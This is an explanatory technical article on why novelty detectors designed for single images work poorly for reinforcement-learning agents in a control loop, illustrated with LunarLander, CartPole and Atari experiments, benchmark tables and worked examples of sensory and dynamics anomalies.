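# Why novelty detectors built for single images work poorly on agents in a control loop

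## Per-input detectors, control loops and four assumptions

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new input resembles a machine-learning model's training data. It matters because a trained model produces an output for any input, including inputs for which its training gives no guidance. A classifier with ten animal categories labels a photograph of a staircase as one of the ten animals, often with high probability. Researchers call the staircase out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. If a detector flags the photograph, a person or a simpler and safer system can take over.

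Most novelty detection methods were developed for image classifiers, and most are per-input detectors, which score the novelty of each input by itself and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers have since applied these detectors to agents, programs that act in an environment step after step, such as the controller of a robot or a simulated spacecraft. An agent works in a control loop, where each action changes the situation it meets next. Per-input detectors are much less effective there because they rely on four assumptions that image benchmarks satisfy almost by construction.

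### Score, threshold and alarm

A per-input detector starts from training inputs drawn independently from one distribution. A scoring function S assigns each input x a number S(x), and the detector raises an alarm if S(x) exceeds a threshold τ. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem this way, with high scores for novel inputs. Other papers score normality and flag low values, which only changes the sign.

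The threshold τ can be set from normal data alone, which is useful because nobody can list in advance everything novel that might turn up. An engineer holds back some normal inputs from the fitting, scores them, and sets τ so that only a tolerable share of the scores exceeds it. With 1,000 held-out images and a tolerance of 5%, τ goes just below the fiftieth-highest score. The share of normal inputs that raise an alarm is the false-alarm rate.

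Researchers do need novel examples to compare detectors, and they usually measure performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three novel inputs score 4, 5 and 7, the novel input scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible novel-normal pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

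The false-alarm rate at 95% detection does involve a threshold. One lowers τ until 95% of the novel inputs raise an alarm, then measures the fraction of normal inputs that also raise one. In the toy example, τ must drop below 4 to catch all three novel inputs. The normal input with score 6 then raises an alarm as well, so the false-alarm rate is 25%.

Image papers tend to use the same abbreviation, FPR@95, for the reverse quantity. They set τ so that 95% of the *normal* inputs pass, then report the share of novel inputs that also pass. On the toy data, a threshold of 6 passes every normal input and two of the three novel ones, which gives 67%. "Miss rate at 5% false alarms" is a better name for this quantity. Readers who move between the two literatures can confuse the two measures, because *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for agents, counts the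 anomalies as the positives and so reports the actual false-alarm rate.

Novel examples can also be used to fit the score itself, but the measured gains deserve some suspicion. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear rule to the internal features of classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 categories, to separate ImageNet pictures from a collection of novel ones. The rule reached an AUROC of 0.989 on fresh images from that same novel collection. When they fitted it only on other novel collections, it reached 0.917, against 0.891 for a score not fitted to novel data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the rule reached 0.945 when the fitting data included the test collection and 0.747 when they didn't, which is below the unfitted score's 0.808. Much of what the rule learned was what a particular dataset looks like.

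### Three standard scores

The simplest score uses only the classifier's output. The last layer of a classifier produces one number z_c for each class c, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a classifier's maximum softmax probability as a sign that an input is normal. The corresponding novelty score is S(x) = −max_c p(c | x). If three classes have outputs 5, 1 and 0 before the softmax, the maximum probability is 0.98. With outputs 2, 1 and 0 it is 0.67, so the second input counts as more novel.

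The top-class probability is a bad guide to confidence on its own. The softmax exponentiates the classifier's outputs, which magnifies small differences between them. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class an average probability of 91%. Real digits mostly scored even higher, so the probability still separated digits from noise, with an AUROC of 0.90. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes was 0.95.

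Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved the score from the output to the network's features. Let f(x) be the activations of the penultimate layer, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes its outputs. From the training images one computes the mean μ_c of f(x) for each class, and a single covariance matrix V, which records how the features spread around their own class means and which all classes share. The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance and the score are

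d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),  S(x) = min_c d_c(x)

The inverse covariance scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance, and a deviation of 2 in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

This score is justified by the fact that if each class's features followed a Gaussian distribution with a common covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, and a softmax classifier may well have features that are far from Gaussian. Lee and colleagues therefore also showed that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, by this distance, was about as accurate as the original classifier. They then tested detection with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of house numbers as the novel data.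 At a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal images, the maximum softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. A version that combined several layers and slightly perturbed each input detected 96%, though Lee and Kang point out that its layer weights are fitted by regression on both normal and novel images.

The plain version has done less well in later comparisons. Yahiaoui and colleagues list AUROC figures from OpenOOD, a standard image benchmark that divides novel datasets into "far" ones, which look unlike the training data, and "near" ones, which contain similar kinds of object.

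| Normal data and network | Softmax, far | Mahalanobis, far | Softmax, near | Mahalanobis, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The Mahalanobis score trails on the three ResNets, which are convolutional networks, but leads on ViT-B/16, a transformer. Which detector works best also depends on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared an architecture and training set and differed only in how they were trained. No detector was best on all of them.

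The third score is the negative log density, S(x) = −log p(x), where p is a probability model fitted to the normal inputs, usually by maximising the average log density of the training data. Inputs in sparsely populated regions therefore score high. The Mahalanobis distance belongs to this family, since for a single Gaussian −log p(x) is half the distance plus a constant.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) gives a clean argument for using density to detect novelty. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector that catches the largest share of novel inputs at every false-alarm rate ranks inputs by the ratio p_novel(x) / p_normal(x). If novel inputs are spread uniformly, the numerator is constant, and this ranking is the same as ranking by −log p_normal(x). The weak point is the assumption of uniformity, which depends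 on the coordinates. If y = g(x) is a new way of measuring the same quantity, the density of y is the density of x divided by |g′(x)|. Stretching the axis tenfold around a point cuts the density there to a tenth, so a typical input can appear rare although the data have not changed.

For images, the choice of coordinates mattered a great deal. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on the pixels of CIFAR-10 and measured bits per dimension, which fall as density rises. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 and house numbers scored 2.39. The model assigned higher density to house numbers, which were absent from its training, than to the animals and vehicles it had trained on, so a detector built on it would have flagged the wrong images. Two other types of density model behaved the same way. Järve and colleagues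 fitted their model to a classifier's features instead and obtained a usable detector, with an AUROC of 0.87 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.73 with the roles reversed.

On image benchmarks in 2026, novelty detectors range from nearly perfect to poor. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) paired one strong ImageNet classifier with 21 detectors and tested them on eleven established collections of novel images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector for each collection missed between 1.2% (photographs of plants) and 48.2% of the images. They also built a harder collection of 655 photographs that are in ImageNet under a wrong label and fit none of its 1,000 categories. The best miss rate on that collection was 65.0%, even though the AUROC of 0.84 was about the same as on the hardest older collection.

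### The agent's loop

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and reward. At each time step t, the environment is in a state s_t, which includes everything that determines what happens next. The agent receives an observation o_t, the part of the state that its sensors deliver, and uses its policy, a learned rule, to choose an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s_t, a_t). These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. The agent receives a reward r_t and the next observation, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends, for instance because the task is over. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually discounting later ones. The standard formalization is a Markov decision process, the tuple (S, A, P, R) of the set of states, the set of actions, the transition probabilities and the reward function.

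Gym, a library of simulated tasks, reduces the loop to two lines of code, one that computes an action from the current observation and one that passes the action to the simulator and gets back an observation, a reward and a flag for the end of the episode. Among its tasks is LunarLander, which several experiments on novelty detection use. A small spacecraft descends towards a landing pad at coordinates (0, 0). According to Gym's *Lunar Lander* page, the agent receives eight numbers:

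- the horizontal and vertical position
- the horizontal and vertical velocity
- the tilt and the angular velocity
- two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground

Lunar Lander has four actions: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine. Fuel is unlimited. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant that reports the parts of the reward separately, gives +100 for a successful landing, −100 for a crash, a shaping reward along the way, and penalties for using the main and side engines. Its position values range from −2.5 to 2.5, and its velocities from −10 to 10.

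In one step, with invented figures, the lander starts at height 1.00 with a vertical velocity of −0.50. The policy fires the main engine, and the next observation has height 0.99 and velocity −0.48. If the policy had done nothing, gravity would have taken the velocity to −0.53. Either way, the eight numbers in the new observation are very close to the old ones, and the agent's action determines which observation it receives.

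As long as gravity and engine power stay fixed, the eight numbers determine nearly everything about the next step. An environment is fully observable when the observation contains the whole state. Without the three velocity readings (horizontal, vertical and angular), the task would be partially observable, because a lander at height 1.00 could be rising or falling and the agent would need earlier observations to tell which.

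*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of anomaly by where they enter the control loop. A sensory anomaly, such as a faulty altimeter, changes what the agent observes but not the dynamics. It can also make a fully observable task partially observable if the corrupted reading no longer determines the state. A dynamics anomaly, such as stronger gravity or a weak engine, changes the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Nasvytis and colleagues call dynamics anomalies semantic, by analogy with new object classes in image recognition.

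A per-input detector is easy to attach to an agent. An engineer runs the trained policy in the normal environment, records episodes, and fits S and τ to the pooled observations as if they were images. LunarLander has no classes, so the Mahalanobis score needs only one mean and one covariance matrix for the eight numbers in each observation. A density model can be fitted as before. A rough counterpart to the maximum softmax probability is the probability the policy assigns to its most likely action, though this may be low simply because two actions are equally good. While the agent runs, the detector computes S(o_t) at every step and raises an alarm whenever it exceeds τ.

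### Four assumptions

This recipe, and the way researchers measure its success, takes over four assumptions from image classification.

1. Test inputs are independent draws. Krumpl and colleagues write the distribution of test inputs as a mixture, P_test = (1 − π) P_normal + π P_novel, with an unknown share π of novel inputs, and independence adds that the joint probability of several test inputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Rozumnyi and colleagues rely on it when they calculate that 655 images pin a miss rate down to a standard error of at most 1.95 percentage points. In a control loop each observation grows out of the one before it, so a long run of observations can hold far less information than its length suggests.

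2. The inputs do not depend on the system's outputs. Stated exactly, P_test stays the same whichever classifier is in place: swap every label the classifier produces for another, and the next image is still the same image. An agent's action enters P(s′ | s, a), and the policy therefore helps to generate its own later inputs.

3. An error occurs, and can be scored, at the input that caused it. Each input x has a correct label y, and whether the output f(x) is wrong depends on x and y alone, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel could ask whether a classifier errs on one particular test example. A badly timed engine burn may do no visible harm for many steps and show up only when the lander crashes.

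4. The input holds the evidence of novelty. Single inputs must have a different distribution under novel conditions than under normal ones, because if P_novel(x) = P_normal(x) for every x, any scoring function whatever has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A change in gravity or engine power alters how one observation leads to the next, and each observation on its own may still be one that a normal flight produces.

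## Changes that a single observation can show

The fourth assumption, that the input contains the evidence of novelty, is true for agents when an anomaly changes the observation itself. Most early experiments on novelty detection for agents used such anomalies. These experiments date from 2019 to 2021, so their scores are outdated, but they are still a good guide to what a per-input detector can do for an agent.

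### Uncertainty in the agent's own network

Many agents learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, and pick the action with the highest value. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) used the network's uncertainty about Q as a novelty score in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from having too little data. This uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data, so the score, like the negative log density, is higher where training data are sparse.

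To estimate it, they gave the network ten output heads, trained each on its own random share of the data, and took the variance of the ten outputs. If three heads put the value of an action at 79, 80 and 81, for example, the variance is 0.67. In an unfamiliar state, where no training data brought the heads into agreement, their outputs might be 40, 75 and 100, with a variance of about 606. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network several times, switching off random units each time, and takes the variance of the results.

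The test used a 12 by 4 grid in which the agent started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half. After training, the researchers swapped the two sides. The ten-headed network's uncertainty was higher in the swapped grid than in the familiar one throughout 10,000 training episodes. With dropout, uncertainty became higher in the familiar grid partway through training. These figures are averages over episodes and 30 runs, so they don't show how well a single observation separates the two grids.

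The same group's next paper, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), did classify single observations. The threshold for its detector, UBOOD, was the mean uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. If the uncertainties followed a Gaussian distribution, about 16% of normal steps would exceed that threshold. The group tested UBOOD on a similar grid and on a LunarLander variant in which the landing pad moved and its coordinates were added to the observation. Each test configuration shifted the start and goal, or the pad, a little further from the positions used in training.

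The scores reported are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of novel inputs that raise an alarm). On the grid, the ten-headed versions scored between 0.674 on the mildest shift and 0.958 on the fifth. On LunarLander, the best score was 0.903, on the largest shift. The dropout versions scored between 0.020 and 0.738 on the grid and between 0.280 and 0.484 on LunarLander.

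The lowest F1 scores are weaker than they look, because a detector that flags everything scores 0.667 on a test set that is half novel. But the mildest shift was also a strange target for a detector. It moved the ranges of start and goal columns by one each, so 16 of its 25 combinations of start and goal column also occur in training. By the fifth shift, the goal is always in a column where it never appeared in training, and a single observation can reveal this because every observation contains the goal's position.

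Some agents learn a policy directly and have no Q-function. For these, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, scored each observation by the entropy of the policy's action probabilities:

H(o) = −Σ_a π(a | o) log π(a | o)

Training is expected to make the policy strongly favor one action in familiar states, so high entropy in its action probabilities suggests a new state. With four actions, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, while four equal probabilities give 1.39. Two equally good actions also make the entropy high, even in a familiar state, and the probability of the top action has the same weakness.

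The researchers tested the detector on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Each agent trained on four levels, and frames from other levels counted as novel. Of 40 training runs, 8 reached the game's maximum score, and the detector's median AUROC over those 8 was 0.63. Three general-purpose detectors fitted to the frames reached 0.65, 0.65 and 0.69. The best result, 0.74, came from the entropy of the policy after its first training update, when the agent could hardly play. This is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the detector's score. The researchers guess that the network learns general features of the images early on and later narrows down to the features that matter for winning, which may be less useful for telling levels apart.

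### Changed physics and corrupted frames

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) built a test set from three standard tasks in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. In Pendulum, it swings a pole upright, and in Pong, it plays the Atari table-tennis game from images. They changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces in CartPole and Pendulum, often by a factor of five or more, and corrupted the Pong images with noise, blur or pixelation. The scores were again uncertainties, from dropout, DropConnect (which drops individual weights instead of units) and an ensemble of separately trained networks.

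Their main tables give the best of five trials. The averages, which they put in an appendix, are a fairer summary.

| Task and change | Detector | Best AUROC | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole length 2 (normally 0.5) | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| CartPole, gravity 78.4 (normally 9.8) | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| CartPole, force 2.5 (normally 10) | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| Pendulum, gravity 50 (normally 10) | Dropout | 0.727 | 0.661 |
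| Pendulum, pole length 0.1 (normally 1) | Ensemble | 0.619 | 0.602 |
| Pong, strongest Gaussian noise | Ensemble | 0.831 | 0.825 |
| Pong, mildest blur of three | Ensemble | 0.910 | 0.897 |
| Pong, stronger pixelation of two | Ensemble | 0.634 | 0.634 |

Per-input detectors did detect changes in the dynamics of CartPole, but Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro ran them only on versions of the task in which the trained agent failed. A failing agent passes through tilts and speeds that a successful agent rarely meets, and these appear in single observations. Pendulum may be harder for the detectors because a swinging pole visits every angle in training and the simulator caps its speed, so stronger gravity leads to few new observations, though this is conjecture. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro point to the learning algorithm, which differed between the two tasks, and say that more experiments are needed.

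In Pong, stronger noise was easier to detect, as one would expect, and the ensemble's mean AUROC rose from 0.635 to 0.825 over three levels. Stronger blur and pixelation were harder to detect, with the mean AUROC falling from 0.897 to 0.834 for blur and from 0.823 to 0.634 for pixelation. The score measures how much several Q-networks disagree, which need not increase with the damage to the image. A heavily blurred frame may retain so little information that the networks agree again.

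### Distance from the frames of each action

The Mahalanobis score can be applied to agents by treating the chosen action as the class. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) took the penultimate-layer activations of a trained policy network and reduced them to 50 dimensions. They then grouped the frames by the action the policy chose and computed a mean and a covariance matrix for each group. The novelty score of a new frame is its distance to the nearest group. Unlike Lee and colleagues' image detector, theirs uses a separate covariance for each class. If the features are Gaussian, the distance follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, so they could set a threshold of 67.5 for a 5% false-alarm rate without holding out any frames.

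A robust version estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of the frames, so a few odd frames can't inflate the covariance. The tests used six Atari games with three kinds of anomaly: random noise, adversarial noise (computed from the policy network to push it toward its worst action) and frames from a different game. Half the test frames were anomalous, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

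| Normal game | Anomaly | Plain accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Breakout | Noise, standard deviation 0.04 | 63.3% | 88.5% |
| Breakout | Weak adversarial noise | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| Breakout | Frames from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Asterix | Frames from Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| Fishing Derby | Frames from Tutankham | 50.4% | 62.0% |
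| Enduro | Frames from Tutankham | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| Tutankham | Frames from Enduro | 99.1% | 94.9% |

Accuracy at a fixed threshold depends on both how well the score ranks the frames and how well the threshold suits the score. On Enduro, the robust version scored the same 95.9% on five of the six anomalies, probably because it caught every anomalous frame and raised false alarms on about 8% of the normal ones. The plain version reached 99.4% on Enduro's adversarial frames, so it can have raised false alarms on at most 1.2% of normal frames. The threshold was meant to give 5%, so it was too strict for the robust version and too loose for the plain one. Some of the plain version's results near 50% may therefore come from the threshold rather than the score. AUROC would have settled this because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

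The journal version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), calls the method MDX. It adds tests on classical control tasks and simulated driving, and a variant that doesn't need the Gaussian assumption.

### Pattern recognition with an agent as the data source

Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that experiments like these hardly concern agents. The anomalies were noise, mirrored layouts, new game levels or frames from another game. Each of these changes the observation itself, so one can pool the observations, ignore their order and run an ordinary detector on them. Reinforcement learning "merely serves as the data source". They add that noise is easy to simulate and train against, that few real attackers could use the internals of an agent's network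 to edit its observations, and that a pretrained vision model could very likely spot frames from another game. This is partly self-criticism, since Müller, Illium and their co-author Claudia Linnhoff-Popien had also co-written the policy-entropy paper.

They are right about the methods. None of these scores uses the previous observation, and those that use the action use it only as a class label. The remark about vision models is less damaging than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues' plain detector did no better than guessing on several sets of frames from other games. The tests may have been easy in principle, but detectors built on the agent's own features still failed some of them.

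Some real faults show up in a single observation. If LunarLander's altimeter dies and reads 0, that height is normal on its own, since every landing ends there. But a lander usually falls faster when it is high, so a fast descent at height 0 is unusual. With invented figures, suppose height averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4, vertical velocity averages −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is −0.8. A healthy observation with height 1.1 and velocity −0.5 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.1. When the altimeter dies, the height reading drops to 0 and the squared distance rises to 19.1. A per-input detector would raise an alarm at the first faulty step.

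A dead tilt sensor is hard to detect because a lander that is flying well is upright, so a tilt of 0 is about the most ordinary reading possible. If tilt is nearly uncorrelated with the other seven numbers, a reading stuck at 0 adds nothing to the distance, and the average score goes down when the sensor fails. A sensor that has only begun to drift is also hard to detect, since a normal flight could produce each of its readings.

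Whether a single observation can show a new object depends on the agent's sensors. A camera image can show a road worker or an unknown traffic sign, both examples of anomalies that Müller and colleagues want researchers to study. But a boulder on LunarLander's pad changes none of the eight numbers in the agent's observation until a leg hits it. Even when an object is visible, the agent's own network may not represent it. Müller and colleagues describe a self-driving car on a motorway that ignores signs of a forest fire because the landscape is irrelevant to reaching its destination. Training a policy to ignore scenery also removes the scenery from the policy's features and action probabilities, so policy entropy or MDX could easily miss the fire. A detector fitted to the raw images would have a better chance of catching it.

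### Sensory and dynamics anomalies

Let O(o | s) be the probability that the agent receives observation o when the environment is in state s. A sensory anomaly replaces O with some other O′ but does not change the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), while a dynamics anomaly replaces P with P′.

Nasvytis and colleagues made both kinds of change with the same noise. For sensory changes, they let the environment move to its next state and then added noise to the copy the agent receives. For dynamics changes, they added noise to the state before the transition, so the next state depended on the noisy one.

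One observation may not be enough to distinguish a sensor fault from a real change in the lander's state. Suppose the lander's height reading jumps from 1.00 to 2.40, higher than in any normal flight. If the altimeter glitched for one step, the lander is really at 0.99 and the next reading will be about 0.98. If a freak gust threw the lander upwards, the next reading will be near 2.40 again. A per-input detector gives the jump the same score in both cases. That score is enough to raise an alarm but not to choose a response, because ignoring the altimeter is the right response only if it is faulty.

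Some anomalies are awkward to classify even with full knowledge of the environment. Take an altimeter that reads 0.1 too high, and a policy that fires the main engine whenever the reading is below 0.5. At a true height of 0.45 the reading is 0.55 and the engine stays off. A lander falling at 0.50 then speeds up to 0.53, where a healthy one would have slowed to 0.48. The dynamics are intact, since each action has the effect it always had. But anyone who watched only the states would see the lander move differently from the same starting point, because the probability of the next state under a policy π also depends on O:

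P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_o Σ_a O(o | s) π(a | o) P(s′ | s, a)

This is a sensory anomaly by Nasvytis and colleagues' definition, which seems right because the sensor needs the repair. But the novel observations it causes are partly real, because the lander does come in too fast. A detector that flags the high speed is reacting to the flight path as much as to the faulty reading.

How to classify the moved landing pad in the UBOOD experiments depends on what one counts as part of the state. Their LunarLander variant included the pad's coordinates in the state, and the simulator's rules were the same wherever the pad stood. Only the states in which episodes began changed, not O or P, so the anomaly was neither sensory nor dynamics. In the standard game, the pad's position is not among the eight numbers that make up the state. If someone moved the pad there without changing the coordinate system, the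 same eight numbers and the same action could lead to a soft landing in one version and a collision with a slope in the other, which would make it a dynamics anomaly. Unseen CoinRun levels are hard to classify for the same reason. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, note that earlier studies had not agreed on what out-of-distribution means for an agent.

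## Changes in dynamics that no single observation can show

When a dynamics anomaly such as stronger gravity begins, no transition has yet followed the new rules, so a detector that looks at a single observation has nothing to find.

### The state at onset

Let the anomaly begin at time step t*, so that the transition out of state s_t* is the first to follow the changed probabilities P′ instead of P. Every earlier transition followed P, under the same policy and from the same starting states. The state s_t* therefore has exactly the distribution it has at step t* of a normal episode. Since the sensors work as before, so does the observation o_t*. For any scoring function S and any threshold τ,

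Pr_anomalous(S(o_t*) > τ) = Pr_normal(S(o_t*) > τ)

At onset, a per-input detector is as likely to flag the anomaly as to raise a false alarm on a normal observation from the same step, and its AUROC between the two is 0.5. This holds for any S, so a larger network or more training data can't help. The same is true of a detector that sees the whole history up to o_t*, so even an ideal detector has a delay of at least one step.

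After that, the states the agent reaches can begin to differ from normal ones, and a per-input detector may pick up the difference. The detectors in Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's benchmark did so in CartPole, where the agent was already failing. But some changes never lead to unusual states. Suppose a robot moves around a circular track with ten stations, always one station clockwise, from a random starting point. Then someone wires its motor backwards. The robot is still equally likely to be at any of the ten stations at every step, so a detector that scores only its position has an AUROC of 0.5. A single counterclockwise move, such as from station 3 to station 2, reveals the fault. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that the Mahalanobis distance can't register such a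 change because it depends only on where the states lie.

### One transition or a whole history

If the agent observes the whole state, the evidence for a change in dynamics lies entirely in the transitions. The probability of a recorded history is

p(h) = Pr(s_0) · Π_t π(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The starting distribution and the policy are the same in both environments, so they cancel when one compares the history's probability under P′ with its probability under P:

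log [p′(h) / p(h)] = Σ_{t ≥ t*} log [P′(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) / P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)]

The log-likelihood ratio between the changed dynamics P′ and the normal dynamics P is a sum over transitions, and each term involves one state, one action and the next state. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector can do better than one that uses this sum. In practice nobody knows P′ in advance, so a transition detector scores how improbable each transition is under P. If a single score is too weak to justify an alarm, the detector has to add up scores over time, as CUSUM does.

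The action belongs in the formula, but it may add little information if the policy always picks the same action in the same state, because the state then determines the action. Mittag and colleagues tested a transition detector with and without the action on six tasks, using trained policies with a little randomness added to their actions. The mean AUROC was 0.958 with the action and 0.949 without it, and including the action shortened the detection delay by six steps.

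Whether an observation contains the whole state depends on what can change. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, note that hidden parameters are harmless while they stay constant, since the agent can infer them from interaction, but that a disturbance makes the environment partially observable. If gravity can change in LunarLander, it becomes a ninth state variable, which the agent never observes. A detector can catch the change without estimating gravity, because it only has to check whether transitions still fit the normal value.

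When readings are noisy or some are missing, a single transition no longer holds all the evidence of a change in dynamics. The next observation depends on a state that the detector can only infer, and the best prediction of that observation uses every earlier observation and action.

### A heavier cart

A cart stands still at position 0 until a constant force of 1 N begins to push it, and at that moment its mass changes from 1 kg to 2 kg. Every 0.1 seconds the agent receives the cart's position with a random error of standard deviation 0.005 m. It has no speed sensor. After k steps the cart's position is ½ (F/m)(0.1k)², which is 0.005k² m for a 1 kg cart and 0.0025k² m for a 2 kg cart, a gap of 0.0025k² m.

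| Steps after onset | Normal position | Heavy position | Gap in error widths | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.005 m | 0.0025 m | 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.020 m | 0.010 m | 2 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.045 m | 0.0225 m | 4.5 | 0.999 | over 99% |

The last two columns assume Gaussian errors and an alarm when the cart falls too far short of its predicted position. Predicting that position requires knowing that the cart started from rest, how hard the motor has pushed, and for how long. The third reading, 0.0225 m, looks normal by itself because a normal cart passes that point about 0.21 seconds after it starts. With an exact speedometer, one transition would be enough to detect the heavy cart, because the normal cart goes from 0 to 0.10 m/s in the first step and the heavy cart only reaches 0.05 m/s. The normal cart also passes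 through 0.05 m/s, but before the first step ends.

### Changes that no detector can find

A history helps detect a change in dynamics only if the change affects that history. If P′ equals P for every state and action that the policy reaches, the two environments produce the same distribution of histories, and any detector raises alarms equally often in both. For example, a car whose emergency brake has failed drives like one whose brake works until the policy uses the brake.

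Suppose the policy does reach the changed part of the environment, but only with a small probability q in each episode. The normal and changed environments behave identically until an episode reaches that part, so any detector's alarm rate on anomalous episodes can exceed its false alarm rate on normal ones by at most q. If one drive in a hundred involves an emergency stop, and a detector raises a false alarm on 5% of normal drives, it can raise an alarm on at most 6% of drives with a broken brake.

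Some physical changes also leave the dynamics unchanged. If the cart's mass and the force of its motor both double, it accelerates as before. By definition, there is no dynamics anomaly to detect, though the cart would do more damage in a collision.

### Recurrent prediction

To detect changes that are only partly observed, a detector can learn to predict the next observation from the earlier ones and score the prediction error. Danesh and Fern (2021) tested this idea in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* on seven simulated tasks: CartPole, LunarLander, Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and four legged robots called Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. They recorded 10,000 normal episodes of a trained policy in each task. For each combination of task and anomaly, they also made 1,000 anomalous episodes, which began normally, switched to an altered environment at a random step and stayed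 there until the end.

Four of the eight anomaly types affected the sensors: random noise, a sensor that reads zero, sensor readings multiplied by a constant, and a slowly growing error. The other four changed the dynamics, through wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, or altered body parts such as longer links and weaker engines. Danesh and Fern made the opposite choice to Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro and kept the changes mild, because an anomaly that makes the lander crash immediately is trivial to detect. On LunarLander, the mean reward fell from 213.5 to 100.5 under altered gravity and to 81.0 with altered engines.

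Their main predictor, RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), estimates a probability distribution for the next value of each observed feature. It has a recurrent layer, which carries a memory of earlier observations from step to step. The detector combines five such models and draws eight samples from each. Its score is the average distance between the 40 samples and the actual observation:

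A_t = (1/40) Σ_i |o_t − ô_t,i|

Danesh and Fern compared it with a variant that averages its samples while predicting further ahead, a recurrent network that outputs one prediction rather than a distribution, and a random forest that receives a fixed window of recent observations. They computed the AUROC within each episode, ranking the steps after the change began against the steps before.

| Task | Sensory, mean of four models | Dynamics, mean of four models | Dynamics, RIQN |
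|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.948 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| CartPole | 0.928 | 0.808 | 0.839 |
| LunarLander | 0.922 | 0.799 | 0.819 |
| Ant | 0.958 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
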